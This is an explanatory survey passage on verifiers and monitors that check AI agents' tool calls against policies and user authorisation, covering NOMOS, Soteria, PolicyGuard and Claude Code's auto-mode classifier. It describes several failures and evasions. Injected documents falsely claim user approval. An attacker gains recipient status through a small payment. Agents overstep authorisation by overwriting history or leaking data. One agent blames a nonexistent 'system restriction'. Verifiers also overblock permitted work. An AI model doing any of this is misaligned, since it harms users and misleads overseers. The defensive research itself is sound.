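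NOMOS accepts facts only from structured fields in the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If a document contains the sentence "the account holder has approved this transfer", and the agent believes it and repeats it, the fact store doesn't change. In banking tests by Yu and colleagues, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 183 cases under NOMOS, and NOMOS blocked it every time. These cases included attacks written to claim that the user had approved the payment.

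For the clinic, this would prevent a common kind of error from spreading. If the assistant wrongly concludes at turn 1 that the requester is a clinician, saying so doesn't make v true, because only the identity check can do that.

Some statements in a user's messages make a fact true, and others only report one. A patient who writes "I object" has objected, and a customer who writes "yes, go ahead" has confirmed. For the first kind, the verifier has to identify who is typing but doesn't need to check whether the statement is accurate. "I'm her doctor" and "this is an emergency" are reports, and they can be false. Excluding the agent's claims gives no protection if the verifier accepts a user's false report as fact.

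Sometimes a database can show whether a claim is true. In one airline task, the customer lies about the booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' check reads the booking time from the database. The agent solved the task in all 16 runs with the check and in at most one of 16 without it. The same approach would work for v if the clinic keeps a register of treating clinicians. It wouldn't work for e if the only evidence of an emergency is a message from the person who wants the record, which is another reason to have the doctor on duty declare emergencies.

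NOMOS's attacks put false claims in documents and leave the user honest, so its results provide little evidence about deliberate deception by users. Tool results can also mislead. One of NOMOS's rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker could become an approved recipient by sending the user a small payment, without making any claim. Yu and colleagues point out this weakness, which AgentDojo's attacks can't exploit.

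It is hard for a simple program to interpret even an honest message. NOMOS checks whether the user has named a file by searching their messages for its identifier. In one run, a user asked the agent to delete file 11. NOMOS refused that request, but then allowed the agent to delete file 1 because the "1" in a numbered list in the user's message matched that file's identifier. A language model would be less likely to make that mistake but would bring back the uncertainty that NOMOS was designed to remove. Some systems, such as *PolicyGuard* (2026), have a second model read the whole dialogue despite that uncertainty.

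### What a proof guarantees

If every tool call goes through a correct verifier, one can prove the following:

*Every call that runs is allowed by the encoded rules, given the recorded facts.*

This holds for every conversation, including untested ones and ones in which someone has manipulated the agent. But it doesn't cover rules that nobody encoded or facts that nobody recorded.

NOMOS's compiled rules for the retail policy omitted two of its requirements, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. These omissions account for 21 of the 40 violations that got through. NOMOS applied its rules as written, and no error message revealed that anything was missing.

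interwhen's Lean proofs have the same limit, because they compare each verifier only with its formal specification. On the telecom tasks, rules based on the policy raised the success of Qwen3-30B, the small model acting as the agent, from 32.2% to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then added rules based on past runs, which raised it to 71.1%, and a check of which tool calls each task seemed to require, which raised it to 87.7%. One of the added rules required the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data, where the written policy said at most 2 GB. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning what the benchmark expected, which no proof about the written policy could have supplied. With Lean-verified code, success was 83.8%, so the proofs cost little in performance.

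A proof about individual rules may also miss a problem with how they work together. If a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy its own condition, NOMOS's compiler lifts the block on that tool and keeps the rest of the rule. But the compiler doesn't detect when two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, which would prevent any useful action as well as any forbidden one.

### After a refusal

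A refusal shows the agent only that one action is forbidden, and agents often fail to work out what they may do instead. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same check and failed all five trials.

Another agent had the customer's permission to book a flight, but its first attempt failed because of a formatting error. NOMOS treated the permission as used up and blocked the second attempt. The agent could have fixed this by asking the customer to confirm again, but it blamed a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a person.

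Most of these verifiers helpfully return the rule or reason behind a refusal. The clinic's verifier could also evaluate the rules on other possible facts and find that the release at turn 5 would be permitted if the patient withdrew the objection or an emergency began. The assistant could then offer to contact the patient. Disclosing these conditions would be risky if the verifier accepted anyone's word for an emergency, because an impatient requester would know what to claim.

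He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to avoid refusals by checking a whole plan before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a set of steps and branches. For a cancellation, the plan might look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked it, and then cancel or decline. Dafny, a program verifier, checks three things:

- Every tool call meets that tool's requirements.
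- The plan can't get stuck before reaching an end point.
- Every possible path through the plan obeys the policy.

The cancellation plan above would fail because it never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the journey. The agent gets the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. Since the plan has a branch for each possible result, the agent doesn't need to know in advance whether the booking is recent enough.

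Checking a plan can also catch a missing step that can't be detected from any single call. For example, one benchmark rule requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. Writing the file doesn't itself break the rule, so a verifier that checks only that call would allow it. Soteria can reject a plan that ends without reading the file back.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each call as it happens. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the agent committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts. Adding the check on each call reduced violations to zero. If Soteria blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan and see which steps remain.

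The next table gives the share of tasks solved without any violation. The middle column shows the best result from an agent with no safeguards or with one of three existing safeguards.

| Agent and tasks | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 35.1% |

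He and colleagues report no violations with Soteria on any model or benchmark. They define a violation using the same formal rules that Soteria enforces, which makes this result less surprising. They also corrected and added to those rules while auditing the results. The gains in solved tasks are better evidence that planning helps, because the benchmark determines whether the agent completed the task.

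Planning didn't always remove the conflict between safety and usefulness. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks in Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and documents, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation.

In a conversation, Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. This suits permissions whose conditions change, since a patient's objection, for example, would lead to a new plan. But it is expensive. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents, compared with 3.1 cents without safeguards.

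### Solver-checked tests

A verifier that intercepts tool calls can't detect when the agent fails to make a call it should. For example, it would miss the assistant declining to send a record that Dr Shah is entitled to. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit of ToolGuard. Finding such failures requires tests that specify what the agent should do as well as what it mustn't.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tests of this kind from written manuals. A language model invents a situation and lists the tool calls the agent must or must not make, and in what order. Separately, the model writes a formal description of the procedure. Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that satisfy either the tests or the description, but not both. A sequence that passes every test but breaks the described procedure suggests that a test is missing. A model proposes repairs,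 and the search starts again.

This produced 285 usable test cases in six subject areas, out of 703 that the model generated. None of the six models followed the procedures very well. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a missing call, either one the procedure required or one another step depended on. Weaker models often changed something before looking anything up. For the clinic, this would mean releasing a record without first checking for an objection. A verifier could catch that error at release, but it couldn't make the assistant respond to a request the assistant had ignored.

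The solver shows only that the tests and the formal description agree, up to the chosen length. If the model misread the manual in the same way when writing both, Z3 would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues inspected the test cases that passed and found no such error, though they removed a few for other faults, such as requiring exact wording. They don't treat agreement as proof that a test reflects the original manual.

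## Checking actions with a second model that reads the dialogue

A program can look up a booking date or a clinician's registration, but it can't easily tell whether a patient has agreed to something. *PolicyGuard*, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, breaks τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements. A program can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the tool call alone. Ten more depend on records a program could look up, such as those showing whether the customer has already flown part of the journey. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation. For example, the agent must ask whether the customer wants travel insurance, and must get a "yes" to the details before changing a booking.

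A guard that sees only the tool call can't get these right. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. In average squared error, the best guard that sees only A does worse than the best one that also sees H by

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

This measures how much the probability varies between histories that lead to the same call. In the clinic, the assistant generates the same call at turns 5 and 6, but the rules permit it only at turn 6, so a guard without access to the history must be wrong about one of the two. A program with a fact base avoids this error if something has added the right facts to the fact base.

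### An unclear change of mind

Suppose that at turn 6 the patient writes, "OK, Dr Shah can have my record." The assistant replies that it will send everything, including the notes from last year's counselling. The patient answers, "Oh, I'd forgotten about those. I suppose you know best." The assistant then generates the tool call.

| Who checks | What they have to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A program that reads a consent form | The form still records the objection | refuse |
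| A program that searches for set phrases | "Can have my record" ended the objection, and no listed phrase has renewed it | release everything |
| A careful reader | The patient agreed before remembering the notes, then hesitated | ask about the notes |

Some real systems resemble the second program. One is PCAS, a rule-based monitor whose published airline policy searches messages for lists of keywords, according to *PolicyGuard*. The clinic could add "I suppose" to its list of warning phrases, but people also write "I suppose so" when they mean yes.

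### How PolicyGuard works

PolicyGuard's verifier is a language model that runs before every tool call that would change the database, but not before calls that only look something up. Its prompt contains the proposed call, the policy, the message history (with very long messages shortened) and an instruction to trust values from tool results, not from the user's claims. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call.

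The checker has two main versions. The *raw-policy* version gets the full text of the policy. The *checklist* version also gets a list of the tool's requirements that GPT 5.4 wrote in advance from the policy. The checklist is advisory, so an unmet item doesn't block a call if the policy doesn't require it in that situation. Kang and colleagues compared the checklists with the policy by hand and found that 34 of the policy's 43 requirements were included exactly, eight were included in part and one was missing. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy.

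If the verifier blocks a call, the agent gets a message of one to three sentences about what is missing and what to do next. An agent that tries to book too early might learn that it still has to offer insurance and get the customer's confirmation. In the clinic, the message could be "The patient has not agreed to send the counselling notes. Ask whether to include them."

### Results on the airline tasks

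Kang and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks four times each, using the same model as agent and verifier. In 24 tasks the agent should refuse a request, and in 26 it should make a change. The table shows Pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four trials. ToolGuard's generated code, described in the previous section, doesn't read the dialogue.

| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | Raw policy | Checklist |
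|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The checklist version therefore gained 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, or 15 tasks in total. Thirteen of the 15 were tasks where the agent should refuse. With the checklist, all three agents handled all 24 such tasks correctly in every trial. On the tasks that required a change, only Claude improved, from 13 to 15.

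ToolGuard reduced Claude's score on those tasks from 13 to 5, a drop that its original test on forbidden requests couldn't have detected. It blocked 71% to 79% of all attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for the checklist version. Many of the blocks in both systems may have been correct, since an agent can attempt a permitted change before the customer has confirmed it.

Across the three agents, the checklist version solved 20 tasks that the agent alone had failed, and failed five that the agent alone had solved. McNemar's test, which uses only such disagreements, gives

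Z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3, p = 0.003.

On the tasks that called for a refusal, the count was 13 to 0. On the others it was 7 to 5, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The pooled test probably overstates the certainty, because it counts three agents' results on the same 50 tasks as separate evidence. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 alone and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. Kang and colleagues ran four more trials with Claude, and its average success rate rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

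The benefit almost disappeared on retail and telecom tasks. With GPT 5.4 on 114 tasks of each kind, the checklist version solved one more task in each set than the agent alone, and the raw-policy version solved fewer.

The verifier added about one cent to the cost of an airline task. It also added an average of 13 seconds with GPT 5.4, 19 with Claude and 45 with Gemini. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to check GPT 5.4 removed nearly all the delay but lowered Pass^4 from 58% to 52%.

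Yu and colleagues built their own version of this verifier and compared it with NOMOS, which checks calls with a program. Neither was clearly better at solving airline tasks, but runs with the verifier took 74% longer. With a locally run model as the verifier, the agent solved only 16% of tasks in all five trials, compared with 32% under NOMOS. The program did this well even though 19 of the 43 requirements depend on the conversation, possibly because the benchmark's customers are simulated and may give consent more plainly than a hesitant patient would.

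### Models that judge against any supplied rules

PolicyGuard uses general-purpose models, but other developers train models specifically to judge text against rules that the user supplies at run time. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to do this and tested them on 543 dialogues, each with its own policy. The policies averaged about 14 rules, and some deliberately allowed things that a standard safety filter might block, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

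The largest model had an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, an older safety filter. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, so it doesn't show which was more common. A clinic would need to know, because a missed violation can release a record, while a false alarm delays one.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also classify text under a supplied policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy supplied with them, and the smaller one 43.6%. This measure is strict, because if each text came with five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples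 can outperform these models.

Neither test covered whether someone had authorised a particular tool call. The newer *AdaGuard* (2026) comes closer by identifying every rule in a supplied policy that an agent's behaviour violates.

### Did the user authorise this?

Coding agents raise a question similar to the clinic's, because a user's request often doesn't make clear how far the agent may go. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether a risky action may go ahead.

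The system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

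*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares three products before and after the checker received an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

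The first column is based on 24, 84 and 35 actions respectively. The fall in Codex's wrongful blocks could be due to chance (p = 0.057), but the other changes are much too large for that. The starting rates are far worse than Anthropic's figures, presumably because most of Anthropic's sample is routine work and this test used harder cases.

A stronger checking model was no substitute for the statement. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorised actions.

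People don't necessarily do better than a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, a clinic that asks a busy receptionist to approve every release shouldn't assume the receptionist will read every request.

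### Does the verifier repeat the agent's mistakes?

A second language model may well fail where the first one did, and if the two tend to fail together, the second check adds little protection. For example, a verifier built on the same model as the agent could overlook the same exception or objection from forty messages ago.

Anthropic's classifier often made the same mistake as the agent it was checking, because both read too much into a user's request. Exceptions to rules can also mislead both programs and models. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 15 of the cabin changes that NOMOS had refused, and in one case Claude misread the basic economy rule just as NOMOS had.

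In another audit, the same model reviewed 160 tool calls that a rule-based checker had already judged. Yu and colleagues found that in 30 of the 77 disagreements, the model was wrong about facts that are clear from the transcripts. In four cases, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour cancellation limit. Another 24 disagreements were about how many changes one "yes" covers.

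One reply is that the verifier has a narrower task, since it judges one proposed call while the agent has to run the whole conversation. There is some evidence for this. As the verifier, GPT-5.4-mini improved GPT 5.4's score by 6 points, although it did much worse than GPT 5.4 as an agent. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o label their training dialogues one rule at a time because general models judge single rules best, and they found that Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. PolicyGuard's checklist narrows the task further. It scored higher than the raw policy with all three agents, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT 5.4.

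The checklist can also make a verifier too literal. Gemini blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't simply "yes". It solved that task in one of four trials with a verifier, but every time without one.

Another reply is that the verifier reads the policy afresh. Kang and colleagues tested this by having the acting agent, GPT 5.4, recheck each proposed change using the same policy and checklist. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 50% with this self-check, and to 58% when a separate call to the same model made the decision. This favours a separate verifier, but the 8-point difference amounts to four tasks with one agent.

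How independently a verifier judges seems to depend on what is hidden from it. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and found that including those messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. PolicyGuard's verifier reads everything, including the agent's messages. In the tasks where the agent should refuse, the checklist version passed two calls, both times relying on a claim by the agent. One claim was that a gift card would cover the fare difference, and the other was that a flight existed. The airline's software rejected both calls.

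The clinic couldn't copy Anthropic's solution unchanged, because "I suppose you know best" means little without the assistant's message about the counselling notes. The clinic could show the verifier the questions and offers the patient was answering, but take facts about the clinician and the emergency only from other software.

The worry about long dialogues remains largely unanswered. Anthropic found that its classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the human testers' block rate fell from about 17% to 5%. But the planted commands were dangerous in themselves, so the classifier didn't need to remember an earlier remark. DynaGuard's test dialogues have at most 13 turns. Kang and colleagues used verifiers only from the agent's own company, so their results can't show whether another company's model would make different mistakes.

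### Letting a model find the facts and a program decide

The clinic can also divide the work. A language model turns the conversation into facts, and a program applies the rules to them. Winston and colleagues' solver-based system, from the previous section, already works this way. Yu and colleagues describe another example, VeriGuard, in which a model maps the agent's data to the inputs of a policy program. A proof tool has already checked that program against a formal specification. For the clinic, a divided check could work as follows:

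1. A program reads v from the register of clinicians and e from the ward's system.
2. A model reads the patient's messages and the questions they answer. It reports whether the patient objects, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear", and identifies the message that supports its answer.
3. The program applies r1 to r4.
4. If the answer is "unclear" and the verdict depends on it, the assistant asks the patient.

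During an emergency, r4 permits sharing whether or not the patient objects, so the program wouldn't need to wait for an answer. The model can't get the ranking of the rules wrong, because it never applies them. If it misreads the patient, an auditor can find the message it misread.

But a divided design can record only facts that someone planned for. In the clinic's rules, n is a single yes-or-no fact about the whole record, while the patient hesitated only about the counselling notes. Setting n to "no" would release the notes, and setting it to "yes" would withhold the rest of the record, which the patient had agreed to share. The clinic would need a separate fact for each part of the record that might be sensitive. A verifier that reads the policy and the dialogue together doesn't have this limit, which is one reason Kang and colleagues keep both in its prompt.

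The errors in these studies suggest how to divide the work between a program and a model. A program could have checked the gift card's balance and the age of the 23-hour-old bookings, but not whether a request to clean up some code covers overwriting its history. The coding study also suggests that models are much better at comparing an action with a stated permission than at working out the permission from a conversation. A model would still have to do that harder step, so the clinic should test it separately, using remarks as vague as those its patients make.
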